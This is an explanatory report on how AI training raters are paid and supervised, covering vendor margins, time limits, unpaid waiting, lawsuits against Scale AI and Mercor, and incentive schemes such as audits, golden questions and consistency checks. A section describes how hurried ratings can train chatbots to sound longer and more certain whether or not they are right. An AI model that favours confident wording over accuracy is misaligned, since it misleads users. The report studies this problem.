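AI companies usually buy this work from data vendors, which recruit raters themselves or use staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that one vendor, GlobalLogic, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google in 2025. Raters hired through agencies earned about two-thirds as much as GlobalLogic's direct employees for the same work, because the agencies took a cut.

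Vendors rarely publish their margins. Mercor, now one of the largest, kept roughly 30 percent of what its first client paid for a software developer, according to Contrary Research. But Mercor was a recruitment business then, and its share of AI training fees may be quite different.

The AI company could pay the vendor by the hour, by the finished item or by the project. As in content moderation, a fixed price per item means the vendor bears the cost of slower work. Suppose the AI company pays $20 for each comparison and the vendor pays raters $40 an hour. A comparison that takes 15 minutes costs the vendor $10. One that takes 25 minutes costs $16.67, which leaves $3.33 for everything else. If the vendor refuses to pay for more than 15 minutes, the rater works the other ten unpaid.

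Competition between vendors adds to the pressure. A rater on Google projects told the Communications Workers of America about a meeting where a manager said people would lose their jobs unless they got their times down, because the company had not yet won the project.

US platforms generally pay raters when they submit a task, while Chinese platforms often pay only after someone has checked and approved the work, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Paying after approval gives raters a reason to be careful, but they also lose money when an assessor wrongly rejects their work.

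### Advertised rates in December 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from the vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. The table shows the median rates at the highest- and lowest-paying platforms in each field.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
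| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps arise because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The median advertised pay for roles open to US residents was $90 an hour in mathematics and science, and the same in red-teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave.

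Less specialised work pays much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide based on job boards in early 2026, puts entry-level rates at $12 to $25 an hour and expert rates at $75 to $200 or more.

Job boards are a poor guide to what the average rater earns, because they list adverts, not the people hired. If one advert seeks ten lawyers at $150 an hour and another seeks 990 general raters at $15, the average advert offers $82.50 but the average person hired earns $16.35. Adverts also don't show how many hours of work there will be, or how many of those hours the vendor will count towards pay. These limitations may explain much of the difference between the $50 median in AITraining.jobs' adverts and the $15 median in the union's survey. The survey has its own bias, because the union recruited people through social media and worker networks, and those with complaints may have been keener to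 answer.

### What an hourly rate can leave out

Suppose a vendor advertises $40 an hour for comparing long answers about tax, but pays for no more than 15 minutes per comparison. Checking both answers properly takes 25 minutes. The rater gets $10 for those 25 minutes, so the effective rate is:

**$40 × 15 ÷ 25 = $24 an hour**

A rater who stops checking after 15 minutes earns the full $40 an hour. Whether going even faster earns the rater more depends on how the vendor pays for quick work. If it pays only for the minutes used, a rater who finishes in five minutes gets $3.33 and gains nothing by rushing, as long as there is plenty of work. If it pays $10 for every comparison, the hourly rate is really a piece rate, and the same rater earns $120 an hour.

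Raters reported both kinds of limit to the Communications Workers of America. One at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, described a harsher rule, under which some tasks expired and paid nothing after a maximum time, such as an hour. At $40 an hour, a rater who submitted such a task after 59 minutes would earn about $39, while one who took 61 minutes would earn nothing. A rater with one source left to check in the 58th minute would therefore have a strong financial reason to skip it.

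Qualification tests reduce earnings further, and 53 percent of the people in the survey said they were not paid for them. If the rater in the tax example spends two unpaid hours on a test and then completes 20 comparisons at 25 minutes each, the job pays $200 for ten hours and 20 minutes, or about $19 an hour. If the vendor cancels the project after five comparisons, the rater earns $50 for just over four hours, or about $12 an hour. A rater who expects a project to end early therefore has a reason to rush through as many tasks as possible.

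Unpaid waiting also lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of the workers in the survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid when no tasks were available. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower the effective rate to $11.76 an hour.

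Raters who wait for tasks from a shared queue also have a reason to work fast, because a slow rater gets fewer tasks before the queue is empty, even if the vendor pays for every minute. A Mercor worker whom 科技迷M calls Katya said that when a manager announced new tasks, colleagues dropped everything and raced to finish as many as they could while a progress bar fell to zero.

Timers can also give a vendor the wrong idea of how long the work takes. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, feared that managers would drop him from the project for being slow, so he switched off the monitoring software and worked unpaid while he read instructions and whenever he went over the time limit. If he spent 25 minutes on a task but recorded 15, his managers would have had evidence that 15 minutes was enough. By hiding their extra time, raters may be helping to keep the limits too short.

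### Google's raters, Outlier and Mercor

GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour in 2025, and "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees, earned $20 or more. That January, union members sent their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, Fraizer reports, GlobalLogic banned workers from using its social channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, lost his job after complaining to Hitachi. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint (Fortune, 2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' conditions.

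The restrictions may have affected the ratings as well as the union. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators were told not to ask each other too many questions, although the company expected 97 percent accuracy. Asking a colleague is often the quickest way to settle a difficult case.

The complaints about Outlier concern unpaid time. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, a former worker, Steve McKinney, alleged that Scale AI had recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse their pay when they exceeded time limits (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). Workers in Portugal, the US and Germany estimated that they earned between $4 and $7 an hour once they included unpaid meetings and training (AlgorithmWatch, *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*). These are rough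 estimates from a few people, but they show how much unpaid time can lower hourly pay.

The main question in McKinney's case was whether Scale AI should have treated its workers as employees. In the US, independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so a vendor that uses them can leave more of their time unpaid. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle misclassification claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel. A settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true. The US Department of Labor had dropped an investigation of the company in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported.

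Scale AI also faces five complaints in Europe, filed by the privacy group noyb in October 2026, about tracking and identity checks on its Outlier platform. Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

The best-documented dispute at Mercor is about the sudden end of a project called Musen. In November 2025, the company told Musen's contractors that the project was closing, then offered them work on another, Nova. Nova paid $16 an hour, down from $21 on Musen (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and several said they had expected it to last until the end of the year. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details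 were wrong, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

Almost every worker in the Verge feature said that requirements at Mercor grew as time limits and pay shrank. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, except that she also had to make the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Mercor said it needed its monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

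A lawsuit filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

### How hurried ratings reach a model

Developers often use comparisons to train a reward model, which is software that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In a common version, the difference between two answers' scores depends on *p*, the share of raters who prefer the first:

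**score difference = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

The effect of careless ratings depends on how careless raters choose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that they choose at random. Suppose 80 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but 30 percent of all ratings are coin flips. Then A wins 71 percent of the time, and its lead in the reward model's score falls from about 1.39 to 0.90. With enough ratings, the model can still learn quite reliably that A is better.

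People in a hurry usually choose by something they can judge quickly, such as which answer is longer, tidier or more confident, rather than at random. When both answers are equally good, careful raters choose the longer one half the time. If hurried raters choose it 80 percent of the time and supply 30 percent of the ratings, the longer answer wins 59 percent of comparisons. The reward model then scores it about 0.36 higher even though it is no better, and the chatbot learns to write more. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only give the reward model more data favoring longer answers.

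A rater who has no time to look up a date can still notice that one answer states it firmly and the other hedges. If raters regularly choose the firm answer, the chatbot also learns to sound certain, whether or not it has the date right.

Two papers from 2023 provide evidence for the later steps in this chain. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward scores during training, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on preferences. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that assertive wording led raters to notice fewer factual errors, and saw preliminary signs that training on human feedback made models more assertive. Neither experiment varied raters' pay, so it is unknown how much of the problem comes from hurrying. Raters with plenty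 of time may also like long, confident answers. Developers can adjust a reward model to give less credit for length.

The evidence that time limits lower the quality of ratings comes mainly from raters. In the Communications Workers of America's survey, 69 percent had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the limits. They probably skip mostly long or difficult tasks, in which case the hardest questions will get the least human attention. The survey did not check anyone's ratings. The closest experimental evidence comes from the Fujian factories, where a bonus for speed sharply increased defects among workers on hourly wages.

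A change at Google may have made quick judgements more common. Raters could previously skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to the union, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite, but not whether the dose is right, so even a conscientious rater may give a higher score to a clear, polite answer with the wrong dose.

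Careless raters are hard to identify from their choices because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people may legitimately prefer different answers. They cite findings that the noise in many preference datasets exceeds 20 percent, but this does not mean raters were careless a fifth of the time.

A hurried rubric can do more damage than a hurried comparison, because developers may use it to grade many answers. Suppose a pharmacist short of time writes "mentions side effects" instead of "warns about bleeding". Every answer with a vague sentence about side effects then passes, and the grades don't reward the chatbot for giving the more important warning about bleeding.

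### Raters who use chatbots

A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Data vendors strictly forbid this because they are selling human expertise and because models trained on AI-generated text can get worse. Vendors' employees told The Verge that they struggled constantly to keep such text out.

One Mercor worker, a retail expert, had to find requests for analytics dashboards that a model would fail to carry out. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Someone paid $40 an hour for three and a half hours would earn only $17.50 an hour if the job still took eight. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail at it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated, and had it rewrite anything that did.

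Figures on how often workers use language models to do their tasks come mostly from ordinary crowd work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reported a share of about 30 percent when workers were given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

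These figures are old and may not apply to raters today. Models have improved so much since 2023 that raters are far more tempted to hand them the work. But vendors now monitor raters' screens, and an expert earning $150 an hour has more to lose than someone earning a few cents per summary. Summarising also differs from choosing between two answers, because a copied summary may contain telltale phrases, while a copied choice is a single click and leaves none.

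A chatbot could improve a rating by correctly working out the areas of two cake tins for a rater who would otherwise have guessed. But letting the chatbot choose the better answer is a problem, because the developer is paying for human judgement. If chatbots tend to favour long, confident answers, the ratings will reflect that preference.

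## Audits, test items and bonuses that reward careful review

Buyers can reward careful review by checking some of the work and basing pay on the results. A reviewer who misses an error in a checked item then loses a bonus, part of the fee or, at worst, the job. Whether this gives reviewers a reason to slow down depends on how much they could lose and how likely they are to lose it.

### When careful checking pays

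Suppose a reviewer can either skim an item or check it carefully. Checking takes extra time, which the reviewer could spend on other paid work. It saves the reviewer money only if the buyer audits that item, the item contains an error, and the reviewer would have missed the error by skimming. Checking therefore pays when:

**value of the extra time ≤ audit rate × error rate × gain in detection × penalty**

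The gain in detection is the chance of finding an error by checking carefully minus the chance of finding it by skimming. The rule assumes that the buyer audits items at random, that auditors never overlook an error, and that the reviewer cares only about money.

In a hypothetical case, careful checking takes 50 seconds longer than skimming and the reviewer could earn €30 an hour elsewhere, so the extra time is worth €0.42. Skimming finds 10 percent of errors and careful checking finds 90 percent, or 80 percentage points more. If the buyer audits 5 percent of items and 10 percent of items contain an error, careful checking lowers the chance of a penalty by 0.4 percentage points per item (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8). The penalty for a missed error must then be about €104 to make up for the extra time.

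| What the buyer does | Items with an error | Penalty needed | Equivalent in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits 5% of items at random | 10% | €104 | 3.5 hours |
| Audits 5% of items at random | 1% | €1,042 | 35 hours |
| Plants errors in 5% of items and checks all of those | 5%, counting only planted errors | €10 | 21 minutes |

Few buyers could charge a freelancer €1,042 for one missed error, which is nearly seven times what the post-editor in an earlier example earned for a 3,000-word job. But losing a regular client can easily cost a freelancer that much.

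Planted errors need a much smaller penalty than random audits do because the buyer knows where the errors are. When only 1 percent of items contain an error, 99 out of 100 random audits are of items with nothing to miss. But planting errors also costs money, because the buyer has to pay people to invent convincing ones, review them, and remove any that reviewers miss before the text reaches a reader.

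The penalty also has to be larger for reviewers who catch many errors even when they skim. Tom and Ines, the two post-editors in an earlier example, found 30 and 45 of 50 errors, so their detection rates differed by only 0.3. With that gain in detection, the penalty in the first row would be €278 instead of €104.

### Why better machines weaken the incentive

As the machine makes fewer errors, a reviewer is less likely to lose money by skimming. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, a buyer who audits 5 percent of items has to audit 50 percent or raise the penalty tenfold to keep the expected loss from skimming the same.

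Paying for accurate results has the same problem, even if the buyer can see whether every finished item is correct. In the invented case with a 10 percent error rate, a buyer who pays only for correct items would have to offer €5.21 per item to make checking worthwhile. At a 1 percent error rate, the price would be €52.08. A careful reviewer would then earn an average of €52.03 per item and one who skims €51.61, so nearly all the pay would be for the machine's accuracy.

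*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Buyers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they decide how many there are.

The buyer also gains less from checking when the machine makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 10 percent, paying for the extra 50 seconds is worthwhile if a missed error costs the buyer more than about €5. At 1 percent, a missed error must cost more than about €52.

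### Recruiters with good and bad AI advice

Economists have also predicted that people put in less effort when the machine is better. Athey, Bryan and Gans argued in 2020 that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which this drop in effort can make the final decisions worse.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a person can accept the AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth a tenth as much to the person as a correct decision. If the AI's advice is 85 percent likely to be right, the person checks and is always right. If it is 95 percent likely, the gain from checking isn't worth the effort, so the person accepts the advice and is wrong 5 percent of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, though the person is better off for having saved the effort. The example depends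 on checking always giving the right answer, which Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity.

To test the prediction, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and select the people who were good at maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could mark each decision right or wrong. The recruiters charged their usual hourly rates, $40.25 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with AI advice at one of three quality levels, and told those with AI how accurate it was.

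The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters and applications.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
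| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, as predicted. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI slowed people down. Perhaps they took longer because they had doubtful advice to weigh as well as the application.

There is little evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions. The difference between 75 and 74 percent could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

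Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have made far better decisions by accepting all its advice. He also notes that the instructions said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

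Extra care should improve a translation more than it improved the recruiters' decisions. A post-editor can usually find an error by comparing the translated sentence with the original, but nobody can reliably tell from a job application how someone did in a maths test.

Dell'Acqua offered everyone the same bonus scheme, so his experiment cannot show whether a larger reward would have kept people attentive. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares a fixed bonus with one that changes according to where human judgement is likely to add most. The changing bonus improved the joint performance of people and AI but also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. A buyer who offered such a bonus to reviewers on piece rates would probably also have to raise the rate.

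### Golden questions

Raters can also be tested with golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that a golden question should have an almost certain answer and look like any other item. If reasonable people disagree about the answer, a wrong choice is weak evidence of carelessness. Raters who can recognise the test items can concentrate on those and rush the rest.

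They tried this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs of AI answers. Two of the nine were golden questions. Half of the participants saw these with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and gave the correct choice. The others saw them without that sentence. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus worth half that amount.

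The researchers then compared how people who passed the test and people who failed it had done on the other seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Golden questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions were apparently better at separating careful people from careless ones, but the evidence is only suggestive. The two gaps differ by only about four percentage points, or less than a third of a question per person, and each group had only 45 people.

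The study also cannot show whether golden questions make people more careful, because every worker had the chance of a bonus. It measured only how well the test identified people who were already doing better.

Two test questions are too few to decide anyone's pay, because a rater who tosses a coin has a one in four chance of passing both. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred, partly because raters can exploit a small set more easily, for example by warning each other about items that keep appearing.

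A longer test needs a lower pass mark. If passing requires a perfect score, someone who gets 92 percent of questions right would pass a two-question test about 85 percent of the time, but a 20-question test only 19 percent of the time.

To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues pick the pairs of responses that a reward model is most certain about, and suggest that experts then filter them. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the recorded one for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

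This method may select questions that are too easy. When one answer is plainly dangerous and the other is polite and harmless, a rater can choose correctly in two seconds. The question about the cake tins would make a better test, because its answer is certain but takes some arithmetic to find. But a reward model trained on hurried ratings might get that question wrong, and then the method would not select it.

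### Checking raters against themselves

Most comparisons have no certain answer, so agreement with an expert is a poor test of care. Suppose 60 percent of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert is also 60 percent likely to choose it. A careful rater and the expert will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A rater who tosses a coin will agree 50 percent of the time.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimate how many ratings an expert would have to inspect to tell careful raters from less careful ones. For three of the four datasets they studied, the estimate was 100 to 500 ratings per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, a company that can afford this much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

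Their alternative is to show raters some of the same comparisons twice and count how often they make the same choice. They call this self-consistency monitoring. It needs no expert and does not penalise anyone for having unusual preferences. In their model, a rater judges some share of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The chance of making the same choice twice is:

**½ + ½ × share judged carefully × (1 − *δ*)**

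Here *δ* allows for careful people who change their minds. If *δ* is 0.1, someone who judges every item carefully matches their earlier choice 95 percent of the time. Someone who is careful with 80 percent of items matches it 86 percent of the time, and someone who always guesses matches it half the time.

Repeating more items makes it much easier to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. If the buyer repeats 20 comparisons and requires 18 matches, the fully careful rater passes 92 percent of the time and the 80 percent careful rater passes 45 percent of the time. With 100 repeated comparisons and a pass mark of 91, the fully careful rater passes 97 percent of the time and the 80 percent careful rater only 9 percent.

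The weakness of consistency checks is that they assume careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. So will someone who always clicks on the left, unless the buyer swaps the two answers the second time. Raters who recognise a repeated question may also try to remember their earlier choice. Golden questions in which the longer answer is wrong would catch some of the raters these checks miss.

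### A bonus or a sliding scale

Once the buyer has a test, it could offer a rater a €50 bonus for at least 91 matches out of 100, or pay 50 cents for every match. Economists call payment per match a linear contract.

Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal arrangement in which the buyer can see exactly how careful the rater is. The buyer's loss is how much worse off it is than under that ideal. Testing more items reduces the loss under either contract, but at different speeds:

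- Under the sliding scale, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. Four times as many items cut the loss to about a quarter.
- Under the bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 100 items to 400 cuts the loss to about 44 percent of what it was.

Increasing the number of items from 100 to 10,000 would leave about 1 percent of the original loss under the sliding scale and 7 percent under the bonus. These rates apply to large samples, so they do not show which contract is better for a buyer with 30 test items.

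The bonus improves more slowly because raters can respond to a more precise test by easing off until their work is only just above the pass mark. They still risk failing, and people who dislike risk want higher pay for accepting it. In practice, raters can ease off by any amount. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, the loss under a bonus would shrink much faster.

In the golden-question paper, Liu and colleagues mention that the bonus's pass mark gives the buyer clearer control over how careful raters are. A sliding scale lets each rater decide how much care is worth the money. But a rater who gets 90 matches instead of 91 loses €50 under the bonus and 50 cents under the sliding scale.

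These mathematical results assume that raters know the rules and respond to them rationally. The paper uses real preference data to estimate how informative the tests would be, but it does not include an experiment comparing the work of raters paid under the two contracts.

### When bonuses improved crowdwork

Crowdwork is the best source of experiments that varied pay and measured quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues had 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk proofread articles of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had put 20 typos into each article, so they knew how many each person missed. The base payment was 50 cents.

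Some workers could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. They found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who had no bonus. Workers who received an extra $1 regardless of how many typos they found also found 1.3 more, but their total pay averaged $1.50, compared with $0.97 for workers offered the performance bonus.

The bonus seems to have been large enough to cover the extra time. In the group without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with finding another 0.42 typos, so finding 1.3 more would take about three minutes. At the $6 an hour the researchers aimed for in setting the base payment, three minutes were worth about 30 cents. This comparison is rough because people who spent longer may also have been better proofreaders.

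In follow-up experiments, the size and terms of the bonus both mattered:

- A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across the amounts tested, each additional dollar went with 1.4 more typos found.
- Requiring workers to match 25 or 75 percent of what others found gave similar improvements, though the 25 percent result was only marginally significant. Requiring 100 percent gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.
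- Asking for 25 percent of the typos that others found worked much better than asking for five typos, although with 20 typos in the text the two targets were nearly the same. Workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more, possibly because they did not know how many would be enough.

On Mechanical Turk, a buyer can reject bad work and pay nothing. When Ho and colleagues promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than those who had no such promise. Removing the fear of rejection therefore lowered quality about as much as the $1 bonus raised it. This agrees with the factory and laboratory experiments described earlier, in which the effect of pay seemed to depend on whether workers expected anyone to check their work.

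Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, but they had no clear effect on transcribing handwriting or short recordings of accented speech. The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95 percent of the words right. The recordings were hard, and accuracy averaged 75 percent, but people who spent longer on them did no better.

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning people can do it better by trying harder. They suggest that buyers run a small trial at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better work. Comparing a translation with the original would probably pass this test, but rating answers outside one's own field might not.

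Earlier experiments had suggested that the amount of pay made no difference to quality. Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people on Mechanical Turk to do more tasks but not to do them better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them to do better work. Ho and colleagues think their results differ because some earlier tasks were easy or came with instructions that made the expected standard clear.

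*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* also reports that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. According to Ho and colleagues, that study offered every worker a bonus of 4 to 32 cents on a base payment of 1 cent. Even the smallest bonus may have been enough to get people's full effort. The study also found that quality changed when the bonus changed from one task to the next, so a buyer who cuts a bonus might harm quality more than the size of the bonus would suggest.

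The form of payment can matter even when the total cost stays the same. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers and paid workers on a difficult task and found that buyers could use pay to trade quality for speed.

All these tasks were short, and the proofreading texts contained far more errors than a good machine draft. People who expect a typo every few lines have a reason to keep looking. The experiments do not show how large a bonus would keep someone alert through 1,000 sentences with only ten errors.

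### Paying people to agree

When nobody knows the right answer, buyers can pay people for agreeing with each other. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on predicting how others would answer.

Two incentive schemes stood out in an experiment on crowdsourced work, each raising the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer, according to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One punished workers for disagreeing with others. The other, called Bayesian Truth Serum, had them think about how their peers would respond. Ho and colleagues point out that the experiment's ordinary performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, so they may have been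 too small to have much effect.

Paying for agreement worked there because the questions had correct answers, and people who tried to find them tended to agree. When raters are asked for preferences, paying for agreement can remove the information the buyer wants. Suppose 70 percent of careful raters prefer the longer of two answers. If all raters get a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and most guess that the longer answer will win, its recorded share might rise to 95 percent. Under the formula given earlier for reward models, the longer answer's lead would grow from 0.85 to 2.94, and the chatbot would be trained on a much stronger preference than the raters have.

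Raters with good reasons to disagree lose the most, such as the only nurse in a group, who notices a dangerous dose that the general raters miss. Moderators' accuracy scores have the same problem when an auditor lacks some local knowledge. A buyer could reduce the problem by comparing the nurse only with other nurses, if it can find enough of them.

### Penalties for careful people

Careful reviewers miss errors too, so they will sometimes be penalized. In the invented case at the start of this section, a careful reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and so loses about 5 cents per item on average, whether the buyer uses random audits or planted errors. With planted errors, the reviewer pays a €10 penalty about once every 200 items. With random audits and a machine that makes errors in 1 percent of items, the reviewer pays €1,042 at once, about once every 20,000 items. Many people would turn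 down work with that risk, including careful people the buyer wants to keep.

Bonuses have a milder form of this problem. A fully careful rater who needs 91 matches out of 100 each week will still miss the bonus once or twice a year through bad luck.

Large penalties also make auditors' mistakes expensive for reviewers. Suppose auditors wrongly report a missed error in 2 percent of the correct items they inspect. With 5 percent of items audited and a penalty of €1,042, a reviewer would lose about €1 per item to these false reports. That is more than twice the value of the 50 seconds that careful checking takes, and the reviewer could not avoid it by being more careful. If a second auditor had to confirm each reported miss, and the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated, the loss would fall to about 2 cents per item.
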